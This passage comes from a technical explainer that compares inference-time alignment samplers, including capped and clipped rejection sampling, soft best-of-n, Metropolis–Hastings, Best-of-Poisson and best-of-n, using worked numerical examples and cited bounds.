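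Clipping and capping together come close to the best possible trade-off, although capping adds its own error whenever the test rejects all n draws. Block and Polyanskiy calculate how large n must be for a total error of ε when only the target's divergence from the reference policy is known.

They give the answer for a whole family of divergences, and two members matter most here. One is the KL divergence. The other is the χ² divergence, which is the average of (density ratio − 1)² over the reference policy. It also equals the average density ratio under the target, minus one. The sufficient numbers of draws are

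n ≥ (2/(1 − ε)) · log(2/ε) · exp(4·KL/ε)

n ≥ (2/(1 − ε)) · log(2/ε) · (1 + 2·χ²/ε)

Apart from constants and the logarithm, the number grows like exp(KL/ε) in the first case and like χ²/ε in the second.

The difference follows from the earlier bounds on the target probability above a clip c. The bound shrinks only like 1/log c when the KL divergence is known, but like 1/c when the average density ratio is known. A clip that leaves 5% of the target above it may therefore have to be as high as exp(KL/0.05) under a KL constraint, but no higher than about χ²/0.05 under a χ² constraint.

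Block and Polyanskiy's construction rejects every response whose density ratio exceeds a cut-off. For a language model, this would discard the best answers, which is acceptable in a proof about total variation distance but strange in practice. Flamich and Wells (2024), in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation*, clip the density ratios instead, which improves the constants. In the four-response example, a cut-off between C and D would remove D from the output, while clipping at C's density ratio would leave D with a probability of 13%.

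That example has a KL divergence of 0.531 and a χ² divergence of 1.64. For an error of 0.1, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Basis | Sufficient number of draws |
|---|---|
| KL, Block and Polyanskiy | about 11 billion |
| KL, Flamich and Wells | about 1,400 |
| χ², Block and Polyanskiy | 226 |
| χ², Flamich and Wells | 45 |
| Direct calculation | 9 |

The last row is for a sampler that tests eight draws and, if it rejects them all, returns a ninth without testing it. The guarantees are much larger because they must hold for every pair of distributions with the same divergence, including pairs far worse than this one.

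Block and Polyanskiy prove matching lower bounds by constructing such pairs. In one case of their construction, the reference policy gives the best response a probability of 5 in a million and the target gives it 10%. Two reward levels about 10β apart would produce this target. The target's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.9, yet after 10,000 draws no rule can return the best response more than 5% of the time, so the error is still at least 0.05. The χ² divergence is about 2,000, which does indicate the difficulty.

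The lower bounds thus describe the worst pair of distributions, not a typical prompt. In the construction just described, the pair also changes with n. A slightly weaker theorem uses a single pair for all large n. Under a KL constraint, its error falls roughly like 1/log n, so halving the error requires squaring the number of draws. This rate can't continue forever for a language model with a length limit, because M is then finite and capped rejection sampling converges quickly once n is well above M, but it may still hold for every number of draws a developer could practically use.

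Flamich and Wells stress that these guarantees require exact density ratios and the exact divergence. A developer who knows neither has to estimate them from a batch of draws, which can miss the tail.

Flamich and Wells show that no algorithm that constructs a response, instead of selecting one, works in general. In their hard cases, the reference policy produces random bits and a small neural network defines the target, so the unnormalized weight of any given output is computable. Even so, no algorithm can get within 1/12 of every such target in time polynomial in log M, unless NP-complete problems have efficient randomized algorithms. The result does not rule out methods that exploit the structure of a particular task.

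### When the sampler rejects every draw

A sampler with a capped number of draws needs a fallback in case it rejects them all. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* takes an extra draw from the reference policy. Block and Polyanskiy return a random candidate from the rejected batch. A developer could also return the rejected candidate with the highest reward.

In the four-response example with n = 4, the acceptance rate is 0.171. The sampler rejects all four draws with probability 0.829⁴, or 47%. It stops at the first acceptance, so it makes 3.1 draws on average before any fallback. Accepted responses follow the target exactly, so all of the error comes from the 47% of runs that reject every draw.

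| Fallback | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (exact target) | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0 |
| Random candidate | 0.348 | 0.273 | 0.224 | 0.154 | 1.19 | 0.237 |
| Extra draw | 0.313 | 0.267 | 0.241 | 0.178 | 1.28 | 0.197 |
| Best candidate | 0.128 | 0.365 | 0.352 | 0.154 | 1.53 | 0.157 |

The best-candidate row takes the most work to calculate. The chance that one draw is A and fails the test is 0.5 × 0.950 = 0.475, and the chance is 0.259 for B and 0.095 for C. All four draws are rejected A's with probability 0.475⁴ = 0.051, and the fallback then returns A. All four are rejected A's or B's with probability (0.475 + 0.259)⁴ = 0.291, so the fallback returns B with probability 0.291 − 0.051 = 0.240. It returns C in the remaining runs without an acceptance, which are 0.182 of all runs. Adding the 53% of runs that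 end in an acceptance gives the row in the table.

Neither this fallback nor a random choice among the candidates can return D. D has the highest possible reward, so the sampler always accepts it when drawn, and a batch of four rejections can't contain it. Its share of the output is therefore its target probability times the chance that the sampler accepts one of the four draws, 0.293 × 0.527 = 0.154. This is less than its 18.5% chance of appearing in a batch of four, because the sampler sometimes accepts another response before it reaches D. A fallback can return D only if it makes an extra draw.

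If all the candidates are rejected, returning one of them at random is worse than returning an extra draw, because candidates with low rewards are more likely to be rejected. Ordinary draws are mostly A's, and a batch of four rejections has an even higher share of them. Flamich and Wells give the error of the random fallback as the chance of rejecting everything times the distance between the target and the reference policy. That product, 0.473 × 0.416 = 0.197, is correct for an extra draw but too low for a random rejected candidate. Their guarantee still holds because it relies only on the chance of rejecting everything, which is an upper limit on the error in both cases.

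Returning the last of four candidates when all are rejected gives the same output as testing three draws and returning the fourth untested, because once the first three are rejected, the fourth is returned whether or not it would pass. The last rejected candidate has the same distribution as a randomly chosen one. Falling back to a random candidate from n draws is therefore exactly as good as testing n − 1 draws and falling back to an extra untested draw. The apparent advantage of the extra draw comes entirely from the larger budget.

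Falling back to the best candidate gives a higher reward and a smaller error here, without extra computation. It is not always the better choice, because its effect depends on how often the sampler uses the fallback. In the five-response example, where M = 800, a sampler capped at eight draws rejects all of them 99% of the time, so the acceptance test has little effect on the output. With the random fallback, the output distribution is almost the same as the reference policy, and with the best-candidate fallback it is almost the same as best-of-8.

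Clipping solves this problem in the five-response example. With a cap of 30 draws and an extra draw as the fallback, the unclipped sampler rejects all 30 draws 96% of the time and has an error of 0.43. Clipping lowers the reward limit from 8 to 3, which reduces the chance of rejecting them all to 0.4% and the error to about 0.08. No rule with 30 draws can have an error below 0.077, so clipping and capping together are very nearly optimal in this case.

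Setting the limit too low can increase the error, though. In the four-response example with a cap of four draws, lowering the limit from 3 to 2 reduces the error from 0.237 to 0.180 if the fallback is a random candidate, but raises it from 0.157 to 0.180 if the fallback is the best candidate. A developer should therefore choose the limit and the fallback together.

### Soft best-of-n

All these samplers need a reward limit. Soft best-of-n, which Verdun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, needs none:

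1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and compute their rewards.
2. Give response i the probability exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β).
3. Return one response at random according to these probabilities.

The probabilities always lie between zero and one, so the method needs no ceiling. They also sum to one, so it always returns a response without a fallback. The average weight of the batch replaces Z.

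*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule from an optimization problem. Given n candidates, the rule's selection probabilities maximize average reward plus β times the entropy of the choice, where entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. The rule approaches best-of-n as β shrinks to zero, and as β grows it approaches picking a candidate uniformly at random, which is equivalent to drawing one sample from the reference policy.

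#### The bias in a small batch

Soft best-of-n resembles the formula for the tilted target, but its output does not follow the target exactly. Write w(y) for exp(r(x, y)/β). Verdun and colleagues derive the output distribution:

P_n(y) = π_ref(y|x) · w(y) · E[ n / (w(y) + w(Y₁) + … + w(Y_(n−1))) ]

The Y's are the other n − 1 draws. The target has 1/Z where this formula has the expected value of n divided by the batch's total weight. Because the batch includes y, a response with a large weight raises the average weight that its own weight is divided by, so the method gives the best responses too little probability. With n = 1, the only draw is always chosen, so the output follows the reference policy.

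A simpler lower limit follows from the formula. If ρ is the density ratio of y, then

P_n(y) ≥ π_β(y|x) / (1 + (ρ − 1)/n)

A response keeps most of its target probability once n is several times its density ratio. Responses with ratios below one never lose any.

For the four-response example with n = 4, the exact output distribution is (0.251, 0.323, 0.287, 0.139). Its distance from the target is 0.190 and its mean reward is 1.31. The capped sampler with the best-candidate fallback is closer to the target, has a higher mean reward, and makes fewer draws on average, but it requires r_max.

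#### How fast the bias disappears

The main theorem of Verdun and colleagues limits the KL divergence of the target from the output:

KL(π_β ‖ P_n) ≤ log(1 + χ²/n) ≤ χ²/n

They write χ² equivalently as the squared coefficient of variation of the weights, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. In the four-response example with n = 4, the limit is 0.34 and the true value is 0.10.

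The lower limit on P_n also bounds the total variation distance by (χ² + ¼)/n, which comes from summing the possible shortfalls over responses with ρ > 1. In the four-response example, 19 draws are therefore enough for an error of 0.1, while Flamich and Wells's χ² guarantee requires 45. The number of draws that soft best-of-n needs grows as χ²/ε, which is the best possible growth in the worst case. This removes the logarithm, and the method does not require knowing M, Z or χ². *Stein Guidance without Gradients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern for a sampler that repeats this kind of weighted selection at every generation step, with a constructed example where the error is proportional to the number of steps divided by the number of parallel samples.

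The total variation error can shrink faster than 1/√n, although Verdun and colleagues also state that it can't. For two equally likely responses with weights 3 and 1, the errors at n = 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 0.25, 0.125, 0.056 and 0.026, so each doubling of n roughly halves the error. Their upper bound of order 1/n on the KL divergence is correct, but the true divergence often falls faster.

When the bound is known and n is well above M, the capped sampler improves much faster than soft best-of-n. At n = 30 in the four-response example, soft best-of-n has an error of about 0.03, and capped rejection sampling with an extra draw as the fallback has an error of 0.0015. The capped sampler's error falls exponentially with n because each further test multiplies the chance of rejecting everything by 0.829.

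For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues remove χ² from the guarantee:

KL(π_β ‖ P_n) ≤ (1/n) · sinh²(1/(2β))

The divergence is at most ε if β ≥ 1/log(1 + 4nε). With ε = 0.01, this condition requires 43 draws at β = 1, about 1,340 at β = 0.25 and about 551,000 at β = 0.1. For small β, the number grows like e^(1/β), as does the worst-case number of draws for exact sampling. A typical prompt may need far fewer draws.

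They also limit the loss of reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a maximum of 1, the output's mean reward falls short of the target's by at most a fraction (M − 1)/(M − 1 + n). Dividing the rewards and β of the four-response example by 3 puts it on this scale without changing the target. At n = 4, the bound on the loss is then 55%, and the actual loss is 25%.

Soft best-of-n still needs many draws when responses are long. In the earlier model of 100 random bits, where each 1 earns a point and β = 1, M is about 3 × 10^16, while the average density ratio under the target is only about 250 million. Soft best-of-n would therefore get close to the target with far fewer draws than exact sampling needs, but it would still need billions.

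#### Soft best-of-n as best-of-n with noise

A program can run soft best-of-n without computing any selection probabilities. For each response, it draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and adds −β·log(−log u) to the reward. It then returns the response with the highest total. The added amount follows a Gumbel distribution, and a standard identity shows that this procedure selects each response with exactly the required probability.

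Flamich and Wells analyze a related method called A* coding, which adds Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each weight, with each candidate's noise smaller than the previous one's. If the weights have a known upper limit, the program can stop once no later candidate could have a higher total, which gives an exact sample after M draws on average. If it stops after a fixed number of draws instead, they prove that the error is at most ε when that number again grows like exp(KL/ε). The fixed-number version needs only unnormalized weights, but choosing n in advance requires knowing the KL divergence.

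Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, change the selection weights to target other distributions. They raise the reference probabilities to a chosen power, which sharpens or flattens the distribution, and can add the scores of several models. The candidates still come from the original reference policy, and the weights correct for the difference. Computing these weights requires the log-probability of each response, which plain soft best-of-n does not need.

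### Keeping or replacing one response

Metropolis–Hastings, an older sampling method, uses the same information as soft best-of-n in a different way. The program keeps one current response, starting with the first draw. Each new draw replaces it with probability

min(1, exp((r_new − r_current)/β))

After n draws, the program returns the current response. Zhu and colleagues use this procedure to correct the complete outputs of diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. In their version, a guided sampler proposes each output, and the acceptance rule corrects for the guidance. With plain draws from the reference policy, the acceptance rule uses only the difference between two rewards, so the program needs neither r_max nor Z.

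In the four-response example with n = 4, the output distribution is (0.207, 0.321, 0.318, 0.154), at a distance of 0.144 from the target. This is closer than soft best-of-4 or any of the three capped samplers in the table.

The current response's reward is at most r_max, so a new draw y replaces it with probability at least exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β), which is the probability that y would pass the exact acceptance test. The error after n draws is therefore at most (1 − 1/M)^n, the same guarantee as for capped rejection sampling with a known bound.

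With an exact sampler, the developer knows when a response has been accepted, but a Metropolis–Hastings run looks the same whether or not it has had time to converge. At M = 800, the error after 64 draws is only guaranteed to be at most 0.92, which is almost no guarantee. The program can still generate all n responses in parallel, because only the replacement decisions, which take little compute, have to happen in order.

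### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, approximate the tilted target by choosing the number of draws at random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, samples a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one response, and runs best-of-n with that total as n. Its only setting is μ, and it makes μ + 1 draws on average.

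Their analysis assumes that rewards under the reference policy are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This is true of the reward quantile, the fraction of reference responses that score below a given one, if ties are negligible. The best of n uniform rewards is below q with probability q^n. Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

P(output reward ≤ q) = q · e^(μ(q − 1))

and the density is the derivative of this:

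(μq + 1) · e^(μ(q − 1))

For a uniform reward, the tilted target has a density proportional to e^(q/β). The Best-of-Poisson density has a similar shape because its exponential factor dominates and its other factor, μq + 1, changes slowly. A fixed n gives the density n·q^(n−1), which almost excludes low-ranking responses. Best-of-Poisson still returns some of them, because with probability e^(−μ) it draws only one response and returns it whatever its reward.

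To measure the difference between Best-of-Poisson and the target, Khalaf and colleagues choose β so that both have the same mean reward, then compare the two KL divergences from the reference policy. The gap is at most 0.007 for every μ. Because the mean rewards are equal, this gap is also the KL divergence of the Best-of-Poisson output from the target, so the total variation distance between them is at most about 0.06. At μ = 4, where the matching β is 0.195, the distance is only about 0.01.

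For uniform rewards, Best-of-Poisson uses almost as many draws as exact rejection sampling, although Khalaf and colleagues present it as a practical substitute for a target they consider too computationally demanding to sample from. The highest reward is 1, so exact sampling takes M = (1/β)/(1 − e^(−1/β)) draws on average, which is 5.2 at β = 0.195. Best-of-Poisson averages 5. Its advantages are that the number of responses is set before generation starts and that the responses only need to be ranked. Exact sampling requires each response's quantile, which takes a large sample of reference responses to estimate.

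They also say that the uniform assumption loses little generality, because one can transform any reward distribution into a nearly uniform one. That is true of best-of-n, but the transformation changes the gaps between rewards, which replaces the tilted target with a different one. In the five-response example, Best-of-Poisson with an average of five draws returns E at most 0.05% of the time, compared with 8% under the original target. The close match proved for uniform rewards does not cover this loss. The method suits a developer who trusts the reward model's ranking but not the size of its scores.

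## Best-of-n compared with the exact sampler at equal cost

Best-of-n and exact rejection sampling both draw complete responses from the reference policy and score them, so the number of draws is a fair measure of compute for either. The usual reason for preferring best-of-n, given by Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, is that β is often small in practice, so the exact test accepts very few draws, while best-of-n always keeps a fixed fraction. But the two methods sample from different distributions, and the difference in compute depends heavily on how the rewards are spread.

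### Output and cost in the running example

Best-of-n returns a response y when at least one draw is y and no draw scores higher. If all rewards are distinct, the probability of this is

P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

where F(y) is the reference probability of scoring at or below y, and F⁻(y) is the probability of scoring strictly below it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive this formula. For response B in the four-response example, best-of-4 gives 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.347.

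| Sampler | Mean draws | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.185 | 1.713 | 0.566 |
| Exact, β = 1 | 5.9 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.763 | 0.531 |
| Best-of-6 | 6 | 0.016 | 0.247 | 0.473 | 0.265 | 1.987 | 0.882 |
| Exact, β = 0.819 | 7.5 | 0.096 | 0.196 | 0.332 | 0.375 | 1.987 | 0.779 |

The exact sampler at β = 1 gets more reward than best-of-4 and stays closer to the reference policy, but takes 5.9 draws instead of 4. Best-of-6 gets much more reward than the exact sampler at β = 1, but moves much further from the reference. An exact sampler can match that reward at a lower KL, but needs 7.5 draws. In these comparisons, the exact sampler gets more reward at a given KL but needs more draws to reach a given reward.

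The exact distribution is also more spread out than that of best-of-4, with more probability on both the worst response and the best one. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.19. At β = 1, best-of-n comes closest to the maximum of the KL-regularized objective when n = 4, where it scores 1.147. The target scores the maximum, 1.232.

Adding the rare response E, with its reward of 8, makes the contrast much larger and raises the number of draws per exact sample to 800. With the same 800 draws, best-of-n returns E 7.7% of the time, close to the target's 8.0%. But it returns D in nearly all other cases, while the exact sampler still returns A, B or C 65% of the time. Best-of-800 has a mean reward of 3.38 and a KL of 3.20, compared with 2.26 and 0.95 for the target. Its score on the objective at β = 1 is 0.18, below the reference policy's 0.75. More draws push best-of-n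 towards the single best response, whereas they bring soft best-of-n closer to a fixed tilted target.

### The same comparison with reward quantiles

Replacing each reward with its quantile u shows what determines the number of draws the exact sampler needs. If there are no ties, as assumed in the analysis of Best-of-Poisson, u is uniform and best-of-n has density n·u^(n−1). Its largest density ratio to the reference is n, its mean quantile is n/(n + 1), and its KL from the reference is log n − (n − 1)/n. The tilted target has density proportional to exp(λu), where λ = 1/β, and an exact sample takes λ/(1 − exp(−λ)) draws on average.

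The table below is an original calculation from these formulas, not a published result. In each row, λ is set so that the exact sampler has the same mean quantile as best-of-n, to three decimal places.

| Best-of-n draws | Mean quantile | KL of best-of-n | λ | Exact sampler's mean draws | KL of exact sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 2.15 | 2.4 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 4.80 | 4.8 | 0.617 |
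| 9 | 0.900 | 1.308 | 10 | 10.0 | 1.303 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.835 | 17 | 17.0 | 1.833 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.175 | 65 | 65.0 | 3.174 |

The exact sampler needs at most about one more draw than best-of-n. Their output distributions are also close. At λ = 10, the total variation distance between the exact target and best-of-9 is about 0.03. The largest relative difference is among poor responses. The exact sampler returns a below-median response 0.67% of the time, compared with 0.20% for best-of-9.

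At λ = 10, the rewards have a range of 1 and β is 0.1, so the range limit from the section on cost allows up to 22,000 draws per sample. The true average is 10, because the quantiles are evenly spread and many responses therefore score close to the maximum. When exact sampling needs many draws, the cause is therefore the spread of the raw rewards, particularly rare responses that score far above the rest.

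Normally distributed rewards, which rule out exact sampling, are a case in between. Best-of-4 raises the mean reward by 1.03 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 for the tilted target with the same KL. The figures are 1.77 and 1.92 for best-of-16, and 2.51 and 2.69 for best-of-100. Best-of-n thus achieves over 90% of the largest possible gain at its KL with a small, fixed number of draws.

The close match in the table is between best-of-n and the quantile target, not the original target, as with Best-of-Poisson. Best-of-n achieves this match without estimating any quantiles.

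### When the two distributions are identical

Best-of-n is itself a tilted target, for a different reward. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, point out that its density is proportional to

u^(n−1) = exp( (n − 1)·log u )

The best-of-n distribution is the KL-regularized optimum when the reward is the logarithm of the response's quantile and β = 1/(n − 1). Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises this reward as much as moving from the 10th to the top, so best-of-n works mainly by avoiding bad responses. If the reference policy can produce the same response more than once, a correction must be added to the reward. Sessa and colleagues show that this correction is between 0 and (log n)/(n − 1).

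Anil and colleagues extend the result to keeping the top K of n draws. For K = 1, their general formula gives (n − 1)·log u, which matches Sessa and colleagues' result, although Anil and colleagues write n·log u in their text.

The original reward might already have this logarithmic form. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for n of at least 2 and rewards without ties, best-of-n equals the tilted target exactly if and only if

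P(reward ≤ l) = exp( (l − b) / (β·(n − 1)) ) for l ≤ b

where b is the highest reward. In other words, the amount by which a reward falls short of the maximum follows an exponential distribution with mean β·(n − 1). The exact sampler then accepts a response with probability u^(n−1) and needs n draws on average. In this case the two methods have the same cost as well as the same output.

A real language model has a finite number of responses, so the match cannot be perfect without ties. For d equally likely responses and n of at least 4, Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the remaining KL divergence is about n/(8(n − 2)d²). With n = 10 and only 100 responses, this is about 0.000016. The size of the response space therefore limits the match much less than the shape of the reward distribution does.

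### What is proved about long responses

The best-known result linking the two methods concerns responses that grow without limit. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, assume that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a bounded sum of separate token rewards. They give the tilted target a KL budget of δ per token and set n = exp(mδ), where m is the number of tokens. They prove that

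KL(best-of-n ‖ target) / m → 0 as m → ∞

Balasundaram and Rameshwar replace the independence assumption with a Markov one, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens and the reward is a sum over neighboring contexts. The same limit holds. The Markov assumption is closer to how language models work, but a learned reward for a whole answer is rarely a sum of local scores.

The two distributions, which both papers describe as asymptotically close, are close only per token. In the earlier model of 100 random bits, where each 1 earns a point and β = 1, the target's KL is 11.1, so the matching n is about 66,000. Best-of-66,000 responses average 71.1 ones, compared with 73.1 for the target. The KL between the two distributions is only about 0.009 per token, but it totals about 0.9, and their total variation distance is about 0.57. Best-of-n nearly always returns between 69 and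 75 ones, while the target often produces counts well outside that range.

Longer responses make this worse. The target's count of ones spreads over a range that grows with the square root of the length, but the count from best-of-n stays within a few values. The total variation distance therefore approaches 1 even as the KL per token approaches zero. The theorem supports using best-of-n to get a similar average reward per token at a similar KL per token, but it does not justify treating best-of-n outputs as samples from the target.

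Another difference is that, under the assumptions of Yang and colleagues, tokens are independent in the target distribution but not in best-of-n. In their example with two-token responses, best-of-2 puts the most rewarding token in each position 33% of the time. If the positions were independent, that token would fill both in 11% of responses, but it does so in only 8%.

Another of their results needs no assumption about length or independence. If a method's KL from the reference is within a given budget, and its mean reward is within ε of the best possible at that budget, then its output has a KL divergence of at most ε/β from the target at that budget. For best-of-4 in the running example, the target with the same KL has β = 0.969 and a mean reward of 1.797. The reward gap is 0.084, so the divergence is at most 0.087. The guarantee is weaker under strong optimization. At β = 0.01, the same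 reward gap would allow a divergence of 8.4.

### Why best-of-n ignores the size of reward gaps

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. Whether this is a strength depends on what the reward gaps mean.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) argues that preference judgments reveal only the order of the rewards. The natural measure of success is then the win rate, the probability that a response from the new policy beats a fresh response from the reference policy. A response with quantile u wins with probability u, so the win rate equals the mean quantile. The policy that maximizes it at a given KL is the exp(λu) target from the calculation above. Best-of-n's win rate is n/(n + 1), which Gui and colleagues find is less than one percentage point below the optimum at the same KL. The gap is largest at n = 2.

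Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also aim to maximize the win rate. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for this goal, even when the reward model is somewhat inaccurate. They doubt that a true numerical reward exists when people only compare pairs of responses.

The argument is weaker when preferences are noisy. Under the standard preference model, people choose the better response more consistently when the gap in reward is wider, so one could estimate the gaps as well as the order from enough repeated judgments. Best-of-n discards the gaps, but if the preference model is wrong, the estimated gaps may be artifacts, in which case discarding them does no harm.

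Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the win rate is the wrong goal when rewards have an absolute scale, because a large win should then count for more than a small one. For example, going from response D to E raises the win rate by at most a few percentage points, since D already beats most reference responses, but it raises the raw reward by five points, more than the entire range from A to D.

It is also easier to find a good reward model for best-of-n, because best-of-n depends only on how the model ranks responses, not on the gaps between their scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but it also shows that such a model can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF training. The exact sampler is sensitive to the scale of the scores too. If a perfect ranker gives all responses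 nearly equal scores, the tilted target is nearly the same as the reference policy.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

When responses are scored only as pass or fail, ties are common and the quantile formulas no longer apply. Best-of-n returns a passing response with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the reference policy's pass rate. Best-of-n and the tilted target both keep the reference policy's relative probabilities among passing responses and among failing ones, so best-of-n matches the target exactly for some β.

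Suppose that p = 0.2. Best-of-5 passes 67% of the time, which makes it identical to the tilted target at β = 0.475. An exact sampler for that target takes 3.4 draws on average instead of 5. Best-of-5 also averages 3.4 draws if it stops as soon as a response passes, and its output is unchanged because further draws cannot improve on a passing response.

Drawing until a response passes takes 5 draws on average here and never returns a failing response. A fixed batch of five draws returns a failing response a third of the time. A developer who needs a limit can stop at the first pass or after 14 draws, whichever comes first, which gives a 96% pass rate with 4.8 draws on average.

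*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) considers training a model on verifier-approved responses to match the reference distribution restricted to correct answers. Drawing from the reference model until an answer passes gives a sample from this same distribution, which keeps the relative probabilities of correct answers. Sampling only from the reference model is inefficient when few of its answers pass, and samples from the updated policy are accepted more often.

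Ties also affect how far best-of-n moves from the reference. Beirami and colleagues show that the widely used formula log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on its KL. With two equally likely responses, one good and one bad, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. They found a similar discrepancy with Google's Gemma 9B on questions such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) notes that many tied top scores also keep the KL small in finite pools. If 200 of 1,000 equally likely responses share the highest score, the KL cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61, for any n.

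#### Turning a numerical reward into a pass mark

A developer can also set a threshold on a numerical reward and return the first response that reaches it. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If a fraction w of reference responses reach the threshold, the average cost and the KL are those of any pass-or-fail filter, 1/w draws and log(1/w), and the win rate is 1 − w/2. Three ways of reaching a mean quantile of 0.9 then compare as follows:

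| Method | Mean draws | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Draw until the quantile is at least 0.8 | 5 | 1.609 |
| Best-of-9 | 9 | 1.308 |
| Exact sampler, λ = 10 | 10.0 | 1.303 |

The threshold method takes about half as many draws as best-of-n but moves further from the reference policy. So Beirami and colleagues recommend the threshold method for raising reward when compute is limited, and best-of-n for preserving the model's other abilities.

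They also show how to estimate the threshold method's KL from the number of draws alone. If it stops at draw k, the sum 1 + ½ + … + 1/(k − 1) is an unbiased estimate, which is zero when k = 1. Stopping at the sixth draw gives 2.28. A single estimate is very noisy, so these estimates are useful mainly when averaged over many prompts.

### Practical differences

**Latency.** Best-of-n can generate its whole batch in parallel and always finishes in one round. In the four-response example, the exact sampler accepts at least one of six parallel draws only 67% of the time, so a third of requests need another round. Raising that to 99% takes 25 draws per round, far more than best-of-4 or best-of-6 uses, even where the exact sampler needs only a modest number of draws on average.

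Best-of-n can also adapt its number of draws. If the reward distribution is known and every draw takes the same compute, the best policy is to stop once a response's reward passes a fixed threshold. When rewards are quantiles and the current best is u, one more draw adds (1 − u)²/2 on average. If a draw must add at least 0.02 to justify its compute, the developer should stop at a quantile of 0.8. Drawing one response at a time saves compute but makes users wait, so *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* allows at most two batches. It is less likely to draw a second batch when the first was slow, because the same server load will probably slow the second.

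**Reward scale.** Choosing n fixes the strength of selection for every prompt, at least when ties are rare, whereas the effect of β depends on how far apart a prompt's rewards are. If they all lie within 0.1 of each other and β = 1, an exact sampler accepts over 90% of draws and barely changes the output. Best-of-n still uses all n draws and picks the one with the highest reward, even though the differences may be meaningless. If the rewards are far apart, the exact sampler selects much more strongly.

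This favors the exact sampler when the gaps can be compared across prompts. But *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* reports that raw preference scores are not generally comparable between prompts, so its method converts them to quantiles. Pass-or-fail rewards in mathematics or coding are comparable, and keeping them unchanged maximizes average accuracy.

**Control.** A developer can set β to any positive number, but n must be a whole number. This makes the steps coarse at small n, where going from one draw to two raises the mean quantile from 0.5 to 0.67. At large n, each further unit of KL takes about 2.7 times as many draws. Neither method needs an estimate of the KL to run. Gui and colleagues list this as an advantage of best-of-n over training with an explicit KL penalty, where errors in the estimate can misdirect the optimization. The exact sampler has the same advantage.

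**Diversity.** A user or a training set may need several answers to the same prompt. In the four-response example, two independent outputs are identical 27% of the time for the exact sampler at β = 1, 32% for best-of-4 and 35% for best-of-6. With response E included and 800 draws per output, they are identical 23% of the time for the exact sampler and 86% for best-of-800. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, but strong selection can still make them similar in style or approach.

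Neither method rewards variety directly. A developer who wants variety can build it into the selection rule, as Anil and colleagues do when generating molecules. They discard unstable molecules and keep only one copy of each stable structure, which effectively gives rarer structures a higher reward.

### Experimental comparisons

Few published studies compare best-of-n directly with the exact target, and those that do use artificial distributions small enough to calculate the target by summing over all responses. Yang and colleagues generated random reference probabilities and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible responses, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the target was at most 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 responses, it stayed below 0.5.

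The first figure may depend on how they generated the rewards. In their setup, a reward is the logarithm of a random probability. If the probabilities come from the common method of drawing uniform numbers and dividing by their sum, their logarithms have almost exactly the exponential shape for which best-of-n and the tilted target coincide. Small gaps under such rewards would be weak evidence about learned reward models, whose scores may have a very different distribution. Wang and colleagues also caution that best-of-n may not approximate the tilted target outside the theory's simplified settings.

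Beirami and colleagues compared win rates in a model with three responses, whose reference probabilities from worst to best are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. At a KL of 0.145, best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 0.09, 0.72 and 0.19 and has a win rate of 62.6%. At the same KL, the tilted target for the win rate returns them with probabilities 0.116, 0.645 and 0.239 and has a win rate of 63.2%. Visibly different distributions can therefore have almost the same win rate, so similar curves of win rate against KL are not evidence that two methods produce similar output.

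The closest experiment on real text compares trained policies. Gui and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to imitate best-of-8 on summaries and dialogue, using an existing reward model to score responses. On dialogue, their policy reached a win rate of around 85% with little change in response length. Policies trained with DPO and a related method nearly doubled the length to reach comparable win rates. This favors best-of-n as a training target over those methods as used in practice, but DPO training may not reach the optimum of its objective. A comparison with exact samples, on prompts where exact sampling is feasible, would separate the effect of the target from the effect of training.

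## Rejecting partial responses to save draws

All the samplers so far generate a complete response before testing it. A sampler that tests each part of a response as it appears can replace a bad part and keep the good ones. The numbers of draws needed for each part then add up instead of multiplying.

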